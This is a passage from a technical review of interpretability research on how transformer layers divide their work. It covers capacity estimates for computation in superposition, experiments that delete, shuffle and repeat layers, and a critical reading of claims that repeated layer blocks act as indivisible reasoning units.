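W = E_1 w_1 U_1 + E_2 w_2 U_2 + … + E_T w_T U_T

Here U_t averages the copies to recover the activations of circuit t, w_t contains the circuit's weights, and E_t copies the result onto the six neurons that the circuit uses in the next layer. Almost every weight in the large network belongs to the same sum. Deleting a layer deletes a step from every circuit, so no choice of layers separates the circuits. They are separable in the weights, however, because someone who knew the individual terms could subtract one circuit's term without changing the others.

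Suppose circuit 1 is inactive, circuit 2 is active, and they share one neuron whose value is 1. Averaging over six copies gives circuit 1 a reading of 1/6 instead of 0. In the first layer, this kind of leak is the only error, because the designer can choose how the inputs enter the network and make the first multiplication exact. The leak has little effect there because the construction requires inactive circuits to treat small inputs as zero.

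The main problem appears in the second layer. Circuit 1 is inactive, but its weights are still part of the matrix. They multiply the leaked signal and pass it on. Most of it lands on neurons that no active circuit uses, and there the ReLU removes it. Some of it lands on neurons that an active circuit does use, which have to let signals through and so let the noise through as well. All the inactive circuits contribute to this error, so it grows with T. From the second layer onwards, the average squared error in an active circuit at layer l is roughly

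(l − 1) z T d² / D²

for signals of size 1. Experiments on networks with a single computing layer can't detect this error, which is the largest in the whole construction.

Keeping the error small for every circuit on every input gives the capacity

T_max ≈ D² / (z² d²)

apart from logarithms and constants. Take a network with D = 4,096 neurons per layer and circuits with d = 16. Dedicated neurons would allow 4,096 / 16 = 256 circuits. If four circuits are active at once, the formula gives

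4,096² / (4² × 16²) = 4,096

which is sixteen times as many. If sixteen are active at once, the formula gives 256 and the advantage has disappeared.

The figure of 4,096 is optimistic. Restoring the logarithm and setting the constants to 1 reduces it to about 630. The formula for the average error gives an error half as large as the signal in layer 2 and as large as the signal in layer 5 with 4,096 circuits, compared with about 0.2 and 0.4 times the signal with 630. The derivation relies on approximations throughout, so the capacity is a good estimate for one construction and less secure than Adler and Shavit's bound. Both the estimate and the bound grow with the number of weights, as expected, because the large network's weights have to contain the information in all the small ones.

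The construction doesn't settle the question of depth, because its large network has no residual stream and each circuit's layers line up with the network's, so the third step of every circuit happens in layer 3. The construction supports the claim that circuits can share weights within a layer, and the scattered ANDs support the claim that a circuit can spread over many layers. Nobody has combined the two in a deep network with a residual stream and calculated how many circuits would fit. Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for superposition across layers.

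### A network of rotations, coded by hand

The researchers behind the 2025 construction then tried it out. They wrote the weights of a network by hand, with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons each, where dedicated neurons would have allowed 250. Every circuit rotates a point in the plane by an angle of its own, once per layer, if a switch is on. The switch is a number α that should be exactly 0 or 1, and each layer cleans it up with two neurons:

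α_new = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

A switch that has drifted from 0 to 0.1 returns to 0, and one that has drifted from 1 to 0.9 returns to 1. The formula gives 0.1 for a switch at 0.3, so it does not fully remove errors above 0.25.

The original construction assumed that different circuits have no weights in common. Rotation circuits all contain the same switch, so the researchers had to change the embedding for the construction to work. The changed version worked for a few layers. The average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first three of its five rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. The worst circuits failed sooner. With one circuit active, all 557 beat the guess for two rotations. With two active, all 557 beat it on the first rotation, but at least one failed on the second. With three active, at least one failed on the first.

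The errors matched the calculation while they were small, then grew much faster than it predicted. Once the noise is large enough to turn on neurons that should be off, those neurons let through more noise, which turns on more neurons. By one researcher's account, the theory was reliable as long as T × (d/D)² stayed below 0.004. At the size tested, that allows 250 circuits, the same number as dedicated neurons would. By the same standard, the network with D = 4,096 and d = 16 would hold about 262, against 256 with dedicated neurons. Because the limit grows with the square of D/d, a network ten times wider, with circuits of the same size, could hold about ten times as many circuits as it could with dedicated neurons. Superposition may therefore offer little advantage except in very wide networks with small circuits.

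The researchers think that adding layers that only remove noise would have kept the computation stable for longer, but they doubt it would have made room for many more circuits. That is a problem for one common version of the view, in which a language model contains an enormous number of independent circuits packed on top of each other. Hänni and colleagues argue that if training favors learning as many circuits as possible, the network will probably compute them in the most compressed way it can. The researchers behind the rotation test now suspect that models such as GPT-2 have few more independent circuits than neurons and rely on general circuits that serve many purposes. For example, a model could use the same neurons to look up the Eiffel Tower's location and the capital of France, because both lookups return Paris.

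Both positions are conjectures, and the second rests partly on early, informal work on GPT-2's weights. Which one is right may not matter much for the question of layer blocks. Removing shared weights affects several abilities whether the circuits share them by accident of storage, as packed circuits do, or because they do the same work, as general circuits do. The difference matters more for Ng's view, because if there are only a few general circuits, some of them could be compact.

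### What small networks learn

Training may never find a set of weights that computes in superposition, even if one exists. In their 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues looked for a trained example using the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which two neurons per input can compute exactly. They gave a network fewer neurons than inputs, and it learned to share the neurons among the inputs when the inputs were rarely active. According to Shi and colleagues, one neuron sometimes produced an unwanted output that another cancelled.

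A later example turned out to be misleading. Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network in 2025 to apply the ReLU to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The obvious solution handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, and the network did better than that. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the residual connection. The network stored its 100 inputs as nearly orthogonal directions, and because they were not quite orthogonal, the residual connection carried a little of each input into the outputs for others. This amounts to changing the task from ReLU(x) to

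ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The network was reducing its error on the mixing. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared, and a network already trained with mixing fell back to the obvious solution as soon as they trained it further without any. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single training runs and that the exact mechanism remains unexplained. Still, the control experiments make it very unlikely that this network computed 100 functions.

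Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then got a positive result from nearly the same network. Heimersheim had also worked on the critical paper. They removed the residual connection, so that mixing could not help, and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. If one network gets one function right and is off by 1 on another, its squared errors add up to 1. If a second network is off by 0.8 on both, its squared errors add up to 1.28, so squared loss favours ignoring one function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the new loss favours doing both badly.

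The network still ignored half of its inputs when trained on squared errors, but when trained on fourth powers it handled all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve combinations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations for one input onto the neurons of another, the network's largest output was the one for the second input in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network computes in superposition, though its outputs were systematically too small, at about 81% of the correct slope according to Shi and colleagues. The other tested powers above 2 gave the same kind of solution. Language models train on another measure of error, based on the probability they assign to the correct next token,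 and it isn't obvious whether this measure is more like squared errors or higher powers.

Newgas's network of ANDs learned something different again. In Hänni and colleagues' construction each neuron has connections to only a few inputs. In Newgas's network every neuron has a substantial weight on every input, typically either 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: A, with the positive weight on both, C, with the negative weight on both, and B1 and B2, with one of each. If both inputs are 1 and the other inputs are ignored, a neuron in group A has a value of 0.25, including a small constant of 0.05, and the others are at 0. The combination

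4 × (A + C − B1 − B2)

then gives 1. If only one input is 1, group A and one of the mixed groups both have a value of 0.15 and cancel, so the result is 0. Newgas calculates that this dense arrangement is more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are active.

The difference may come from depth. Newgas's inputs have no noise, like those of a first layer. Later layers have to filter out what leaks between circuits, and using few neurons per circuit is a simple way to do that. In one informal experiment, which the experimenter called preliminary, a network with clean inputs learned dense connections, and adding noise to the inputs made the connections sparse. If the result holds up, one-layer toy networks are a poor guide to how circuits are arranged in the middle of a transformer.

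Other results are mixed. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. The technique gives each output its own channel of neurons, and these channels overlap. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a network that had to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. The trained version only partly used the mechanism the researchers designed by hand.

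For large models, the evidence is only indirect. A network that computes in superposition over many layers needs some way to correct errors, so small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments that found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, and call them weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments that point to error correction for specific features in large language models. But a network might well correct errors for other reasons, and none of these experiments identifies circuits that share the corrected features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has one hidden layer, so it could not split a function between layers, and they list deeper networks among their open questions.

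## The view that depth is a series of gradual stages

A third group of researchers agrees with Ng that early, middle and late layers do different kinds of work, but sees no separate units within those regions. In their view, each middle layer makes a small change to the residual stream, similar to the changes its neighbours make. The idea predates transformers and comes from research on image recognition.

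### Short paths and small steps

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studies image networks that add each module's output to a running signal, as transformer layers do. Two modules, f_1 and f_2, turn an input y into y + f_1(y) + f_2(y + f_1(y)). The signal can pass through both modules, through either one, or around both, so there are four paths. Each extra module doubles the number of paths, and deleting a module leaves half of them intact. VGG, an older design without a running sum, has only one path.

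Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 modules (110 layers) to classify small photographs. Deleting any single module made no noticeable difference, except that deleting one of the few that shrink the image had a modest effect. By contrast, deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. With ten modules deleted, the residual network had about a thousandth of its paths left and still classified roughly 80% of the images correctly. Its error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of modules. They compared this behavior to that of an ensemble, a group of networks that gets slightly worse with each member it loses.

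The comparison is slightly overstated because f_2 is not linear. Its response to y + f_1(y) isn't the sum of its responses to y and f_1(y), so the paths don't contribute separately to the output as the members of an ensemble do. The deletion results are better evidence than the number of paths.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, asked what the modules do to the signal. If a module adds a small update F(h) to the vector h, the loss L (the error that training minimises) becomes approximately

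L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The last term is negative when the update points against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore encourages each module to make a small update that lowers the loss. The measured updates did point that way, most clearly in the higher modules. In two of the four designs Jastrzębski and colleagues tested, the first module made large changes to the representation, up to twice its original size, and deleting that module severely damaged performance. The higher modules made small changes, often correcting the predictions for images that the network had narrowly misclassified. The researchers call this iterative inference, in which each module slightly improves the representation while keeping its meaning.

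But forcing many modules to share the same weights during training gave poor results, so even if every module reduces the loss, the modules don't all apply the same update.

### Four stages in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the deletion and swapping tests to four GPT-2 and four Pythia language models with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range can't include the first layer, because changing it was catastrophic in every model. The last layer was also sensitive in some of them. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

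Small updates would explain that difference. Suppose two neighbouring layers each add an update a tenth as large as the stream, and a 10% change in a layer's input changes its update by about 10%. Deleting one layer removes 10% of the stream, while swapping the two keeps both updates and changes each by only about 1% of the stream. The swap could therefore be nearly harmless even if the two layers do unrelated things. This argument fails if a layer responds only after the layer before it has moved some coordinate past a threshold.

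From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization, in the first layers | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deleting or swapping layers does great damage |
| Feature engineering, up to about the midpoint | Builds features of meaning | Word sense becomes easiest to read from the stream; the next-token prediction is still vague |
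| Prediction ensembling, from about the midpoint | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening, in the last layers | Removes poor candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common than those that promote them |

The evidence on word sense comes from probes trained to tell whether "bank" means the same thing in two sentences. Lad and colleagues measured how vague the prediction was with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. They also trained probes to predict from 32 promoting and suppressing neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and occasionally better than the model itself, which suggests that many neurons contribute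 to one prediction.

These measurements covered 16 models in five families, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, none with more than 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the quantities rise and fall over many layers. Lad and colleagues say that the borders between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Those qualifications are reasonable, but they make the scheme hard to refute.

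### Skipping, shuffling and running layers in parallel

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, disturbed many layers at once. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that they fine-tuned for each task in the usual way. In each model they chose a run of layers around the centre, made it longer step by step, and tried six ways of changing it. On average over the benchmarks, the changes rank like this, from least to most damaging:

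| Rank | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | All run in parallel on the same input; the average of their outputs goes back in, three passes in total |
| 2 | They run in random order |
| 3 | They run in reverse order |
| 4 | All run in parallel once, and the average goes to the next layer |
| 5 | The model skips them |
| 6 | Copies of the central layer replace all of them |

The first five changes made performance decline gradually as the run of layers grew longer, while the last quickly reduced it to chance. Skipping the same proportion of layers had similar effects in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, particularly to changes in layer order, so the architecture alone does not determine how well a model tolerates these changes.

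Performance fell more on mathematics and science questions than on tests of common sense. When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In one example, with only three layers in parallel, Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem correctly but gave 42 × 3 as 142. Sun and colleagues infer that some order-dependent reasoning happens within a single pass through the model.

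The copied-layer result is a problem for a simple version of the gradual view. If neighbouring layers made nearly the same edit, replacing them with copies of the central layer should do little harm, but it did far more harm than skipping them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a format but perform different functions. However, they also found that the copies pushed the stream away from the vectors that later layers normally receive, which would do damage even if the original edits were fairly similar. The safest reading is that middle layers make edits of similar size in a common format, but with different content.

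### What tolerance of reordering shows

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, running a model's middle layers in a random order was clearly better than skipping them. Much of what these layers contribute therefore doesn't depend on their exact order, which is strong evidence against the idea that the middle consists mainly of indivisible units. Seven layers have 5,040 possible orders, so if the middle consisted of seven-layer units that each worked only in their original order, a random order would break almost all of them. Running the layers should then be no better than skipping them.

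The shuffling result is weaker evidence against a few such units. Most tokens need no arithmetic, and scores on GSM8K, where a reasoning unit would matter most, were among the fastest to fall. But that decline doesn't support compact units, because shuffling the whole middle breaks any ordered computation, whether it occupies seven neighbouring layers or is scattered over twenty. A better test would shuffle the layers inside a proposed unit, then shuffle equally long runs that cross its boundary, and compare the damage to arithmetic.

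Tolerance of reordering doesn't show that circuits overlap. Suppose layer 20 deals only with dates and layer 21 only with names, and neither reads what the other writes. Swapping them changes nothing, even though the two functions share no weights and each is complete in one layer. A model could also tolerate a swap because later layers correct the error it causes (self-repair). Reordering tests whether one layer depends on another's output, while overlap means that two functions use the same components. A circuit with many steps would be sensitive to reordering even if it shared all its neurons with other circuits.

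### Removing the deeper layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers that a model could do without. They measured the angle between the residual stream's vectors before and after a block, at the last token of a text, and divided it by 180 degrees to get a distance, so an angle of 18 degrees gives 0.1. For each block length, they deleted the block with the smallest distance, because the next layer would then receive nearly its usual input. The best candidates were usually deep in the model, except for the final layer, which had to stay.

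After the deletion they could "heal" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on ordinary web text with QLoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With healing, models in the Llama 2 family kept most of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until 45–55% of their layers were gone, when accuracy dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing about 35% of the layers in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

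The healed models' loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily through the point where the abrupt drop in their multiple-choice score suggests a border. That score changes only when a different option ranks first, so damage can build up for a long time before the score suddenly falls. The smooth loss is probably the better guide to what was happening inside the models, and it fits gradual stages.

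Gromov and colleagues also tried simply deleting the deepest layers except the last. This worked badly without healing, but after healing it worked almost as well as choosing the block carefully. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between layers rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Anyone who tests a supposed reasoning unit by removing it should therefore check how much of the damage comes from the join.

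Reasoning was more fragile. In Llama-2-70B, removing any number of layers lowered scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Errors building up over long answers doesn't seem to explain this, because MMLU scores stayed robust to layer removal even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are important for knowledge and deep ones for more complicated computation.

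However, they count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Sun and colleagues count it as a "semantic" one and found that it held up fairly well. The two teams removed different layers, and Sun and colleagues did no healing in their main experiments, so the results don't contradict each other. But they make a general claim about "reasoning" hard to support. Both teams found that grade-school mathematics is unusually sensitive to layer removal.

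### Eight languages in one model

If the middle layers share a format, the same sentence in different languages should produce similar vectors there. In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026), Ng tested this by running 64 sentences through Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model. The sentences covered eight topics, from photosynthesis to relay races, in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. At every layer, Ng compared all 2,016 pairs of sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

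| Pair of sentences | Number of pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different language and content | 1,568 | 0.829 |

Sharing a language raised similarity almost as much as sharing a topic, with a gap of only 0.011 between the first two rows. These averages don't show how the pattern changes with depth. In roughly the first five layers, language mattered most. From about layer 10 to layer 45, content mattered most, so a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis was closer to its Japanese translation than to a Hindi sentence about soup. After that, language became important again.

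The changes are easier to see after centring, which subtracts the average vector at each layer. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. The three averages above must be raw figures, although Ng labels them as centred. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the pairwise similarities among 64 of them should average about −0.02, but all three averages are above 0.8.

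In an earlier test, Ng (online name dnhkng) used English and Chinese versions of a fact and a poem. The averages, labelled as raw, were much the same, at 0.920, 0.882 and 0.835. After centring, sentences in the same language with different content had negative similarity in the middle layers, which Ng interpreted as the model actively separating content from language. Some negative values were inevitable, because the similarities among four centred vectors of equal length must average −1/3, but the pattern of positive and negative pairs is still informative.

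That test followed one by a reader, Evan Maunder, who had compared a sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64 and found near-perfect similarity in the middle layers. That result alone is weak evidence of a shared meaning, because in Ng's raw data even unrelated sentences reached a similarity close to 1 by about layer 5.

Ng found the same three phases in MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, and takes them as evidence that some layers translate and others reason. The phases support the gradual view at least as well. Content dominates across about 35 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, with no sign of separate units within that range. Where the range ends is unclear, since the four-sentence test put the end near layer 50 and the larger test put it near layer 45. Ng also acknowledges that similar vectors don't show that the model reasons the same way in every language.

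### Do the stages depend on how a model is trained?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of a model do not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers, and that harder inputs do not receive deeper processing. In its linear maps between models with different numbers of layers, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which is further evidence that deeper models spread the same computation over more layers. Later that year, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found similar underuse of depth in Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, across different kinds of training and tasks, though its measures were somewhat unstable.

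Some stages do not grow in proportion to the model's depth. Ng estimates that all four models in the language test need about 15 layers to turn their results back into text, although the models range from 36 to 92 layers. Sun and colleagues found a distinct final stage of one layer in Pythia models of every size. The two estimates probably describe different things, because Sun and colleagues measured how similar neighbouring layers' vectors are, while Ng looked for the return of differences between languages.

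Deep layers may change the stream only slightly in part because of how engineers keep training stable. Most current models rescale the stream before each layer processes it, a design called pre-layer normalization. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises the argument that this lets the stream's variance grow rapidly with depth, until a deep layer's contribution is so small by comparison that its output is almost the same as its input. *Mix-LN* (2024) proposes combining this design with an older one, which rescales the stream after each layer's update, to make the deep layers more useful. If this explanation is right, the long run of small changes in late layers is partly due to pre-layer normalization, and a model with different normalization could have its stages in different places.

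## Whether a gain from repeating a layer block shows that the block is a unit

If Ng's recipe argument is right, repeating only part of a useful layer block should achieve little, and a search with new questions should find the same borders. Later experiments can test both predictions. Those experiments, some by people who believe in indivisible units, also suggest several other reasons why running layers twice can raise a score.

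### A second search, on Qwen3.5-27B

Ng, writing as dnhkng, repeated the search on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers, and again tested each configuration on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 social situations from EQ-Bench. Ng tried repeating every run of consecutive layers, then ran each layer between two and eight times, then combined several layer blocks in one model. To search for combinations, Ng kept the 24 best candidates at each stage and measured 3,024 in all. Finally, Ng trained a small statistical model on 4,643 measured configurations, used it to score two million others, and measured the 100 that scored best.

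Sixteen questions are too few for a final ranking. Ng therefore took about 100 configurations from each of the four searches, 397 in total, and tested them again on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social situations. Only four had no rival that was both smaller and better:

| Layers run twice | Layers added | Gain in arithmetic | Gain on EQ-Bench | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.0179 | 0.0945 | 0.1124 |
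| 31–33 | 3 | 0.0207 | 0.0972 | 0.1179 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.0279 | 0.0979 | 0.1257 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.0279 | 0.1009 | 0.1288 |

All four are runs of consecutive layers, and none of the more elaborate combinations is among them. Ng concludes that a core unit around layers 30 to 34 performs a complete reasoning operation, and that a longer block helps slightly more because it includes some of the neighboring layers.

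The table is hard to reconcile with an indivisible unit, though, because repeating layer 33 alone gives 87% of the gain from repeating eight layers. If layers 30 to 34 were steps in one procedure, repeating only the fourth should have been useless or harmful, as Ng argued about Qwen2-72B. Perhaps layer 33 contains a whole function, in which case the unit is one layer long and its neighbours are not steps in it. Or perhaps an extra pass through almost any layer in this region helps. Repeating layers 30, 31, 32 and 34 without layer 33 would help to distinguish these explanations, because the gain should mostly vanish in the first case and mostly remain in the second. The table can't distinguish them because all four configurations include layer 33. The differences between the configurations are also tiny. In arithmetic, repeating layers 30 to 34 scores 0.01 higher than repeating layer 33, or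 about one more correct answer in 120.

When Ng repeated single layers during the search, the best gain on EQ-Bench was 0.0131, from layer 27, but on the larger test layer 33 gained 0.0945, seven times as much. One possible cause of the difference is that the unmodified model scored unusually low on the larger test, for instance because some of its answers were in the wrong format. That would add roughly the same amount to every configuration's gain, and the four gains on EQ-Bench do lie within 0.0064 of each other. In that case most of the 0.1124 has little to do with layer 33 in particular, and the 87% figure is not evidence for or against the block being a unit. Checking the unmodified model's answers on the larger test would show whether this happened.

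Ng also notes that the layers that improve the model when run twice are mostly those where a sentence's content matters more than its language. Ng's explanation is that a layer can take its own output as input if both are in the same format. This seems right, and it explains why layers throughout the middle of the model tolerate repetition, whether or not they form units.

### Where the useful layers are

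Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, tried to predict useful layer blocks without a long search. The method passes 10 to 50 short texts through a model and measures how much each layer changes the residual stream. In the first few layers, the size of the change can differ by a factor of 10 to 50 from one layer to the next. One score is higher for blocks just after the size of the change becomes steady, and another is higher for blocks that make unusually large changes. Panuganti calls both kinds of block "reasoning circuits". In nine models with 22 to 40 layers, the top block by the first score was in roughly the first quarter of the stack, and the top block by the second was in the last 14%. Neither block is in the middle, where Ng found the useful layers.

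It is doubtful that these scores detect reasoning. In a 24-layer Qwen model, the early block started at the same layer whether or not the texts involved reasoning. Panuganti also tested two models in English, Hindi, Chinese and French, and the starting layers did not change with the language. Panuganti takes this as a sign that reasoning circuits are fixed properties of a model. But the scores may detect something that happens with any text, such as the end of the early stage in which a model joins tokens into words.

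Panuganti also states that moving a useful layer block by one layer destroys the gain. Panuganti's sweeps could not have shown this, because they moved the blocks five layers at a time. The claim also fits poorly with counting a prediction as a success when it is within two layers of the best block. The best evidence for a sharp border comes from Mistral-7B. Repeating layers 2 to 4 raised its score on a reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, while repeating layers 2 to 6 lowered it by 5.9 points. These percentages match a test of 17 questions, so the gain is seven answers and the loss is one.

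A broader test had 250 questions, with 100 from GSM8K and 150 on causes, logical deduction and dates:

| Model | Parameters | Original score | Score with repetition | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
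| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition consistently helps small models and harms those with 7 billion parameters or more. The gain of 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B is a single question. A score of 60% on 250 questions has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 250) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points, and the difference between two independent scores of that kind has a standard error of 4.4 points. By this measure only TinyLlama's gain, at 10 points with a standard error of 3.6, is clearly more than chance. Both versions of each model answered the same questions, so a comparison question by question could detect smaller effects, but the totals alone don't allow one.

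The original scores are also odd, because Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about ten points higher than the larger models in its own family. Panuganti counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text, with an extra numerical check for GSM8K, so how a model phrased its answers probably affected its score. In any case, the pattern across model sizes is the reverse of what Ng's impression that small models are entangled would suggest, and Ng's own gains come from models with 27 and 72 billion parameters.

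Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found the benefit even earlier in the stack. They repeated single layers in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and tested the models on ten language and reasoning tasks. Repeating a layer in the first 10% of the stack once raised scores by an average of 8.8% of their original value, which would take a score of 25% to about 27%. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores. Repeating the first layer also helped Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by 8.4% and 6.8%, so Panuganti's size limit does not seem to be general. Eyal and colleagues also trained a small added network to set the weight of the second pass. The second pass got nearly full weight in early layers and much less in deeper ones.

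A third map comes from Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They repeated and removed every run of consecutive layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on six subjects from MMLU-Pro. The best results came from repeating layers 18 to 22.

| Source | Model | Most useful layers | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
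| Ng's first study | Qwen2-72B | 45–51 of 80 | 56–65% |
| dnhkng | Qwen3.5-27B | 26–33 of 64 | 41–53% |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 18–22 of 36 | 50–64% |
| Panuganti | nine models, 1.1 to 14 billion parameters | predicted from activations | 9–25% and 86–100% |
| Eyal and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 1 billion parameters | single early layers | 0–10% |

Different models could have their units in different places, so the table does not refute Ng's view. That explanation works less well for Qwen3-8B, because two of the sources cover it. Panuganti's method picks layers 8 to 10 and 33 to 35, whereas the best block in the actual sweep lies between them. Panuganti didn't test this prediction by repeating any layers.

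The same sweep also showed borders at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when Westerhoff and colleagues repeated or removed a block with layers from both sides of layer 6, while skipping layers beyond layer 25 did little harm. They also compared the next-token predictions read from the residual stream after each layer and found boundaries in the same two places. The border at layer 6 is sharper than one would expect from the gradual view. But the two borders divide the model into three broad regions, and the middle one is 19 layers long. A reasoning unit of five or seven layers should have its own borders inside that region, and Westerhoff and colleagues report none comparable. They describe the result as correlational, since it comes from one model and one benchmark.

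### A different order of layers for each question

Ng looked for one layer block that helps on every question. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, instead looked for a separate "program" for each question, meaning a list of layers in the order they run. In a six-layer model, the program 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 5 repeats layers 1 and 2 and skips layer 4. For each mathematics question, they searched through many programs and recorded which ones gave the right answer.

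On the easiest questions, Qwen3-8B got 42.3% right with its layers in their normal order, and the search found a working program for 92.4%. The search needed the right answer to recognise a working program, so 92.4% isn't the accuracy of a usable model. The programs might still reveal how layers group together. Li and colleagues report that 57.7% of the segments in working programs contained a single layer and more than two-thirds contained at most two. If reasoning came in units of several layers, one would expect longer segments.

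The length of the segments depends on the search method. Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced the study on six models with their own search, and in five of them only 21–38% of segments were one layer long. When they used the search program that Li and colleagues had released, the figure was 70–81%. That program could change several layers together only in its first move and built the rest of each solution from single layers, which probably explains the difference. Segment length is therefore poor evidence for or against multi-layer units.

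The corrections were also fragile. Westerhoff and colleagues took programs that corrected a wrong answer using at least two changes, and undid one change at a time. The correction then failed in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. This could mean that the changes work only together, as a recipe would, but an accidental correction would be just as fragile. Suppose the right answer trails a wrong one slightly, and two unrelated changes each make up part of the difference. Undoing either one would bring the wrong answer back. In line with this, wrong answers that were close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be correctable as unrelated ones. How often a correction failed also depended much more on the model than on the difficulty of the question.

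### Extra refinement

If each middle layer moves the residual stream slightly closer to a good prediction, repeating a block could help even if the block is not a unit. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*. In their first experiment, they ran layer blocks three times in Gemma 2-2B and measured accuracy on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Every choice of first and last layer lowered accuracy, in some cases almost to chance. They think repetition pushed the residual stream away from the vectors that the following layers normally receive.

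They then averaged the result of the extra passes with the stream from the normal forward pass. With one extra pass this means

h_new = (h_normal + h_looped) / 2

so the extra pass has half its usual effect. The best layer block was now layers 10 to 13, which raised accuracy on WinoGrande from 68.75% to 69.53%. On GSM8K, which played no part in choosing the block, accuracy rose from 25.02% to 26.00%. The margins of error are 1.3 and 1.2 points, so neither gain means much alone. Most of the results for the two Gemma models did point the same way, while those for Llama 3 8B were mixed. Lys and colleagues also replaced the effect of the loop with random noise of the same size, and both scores fell slightly below the original. This suggests that the direction of the change matters, although the differences are again within the margins of error.

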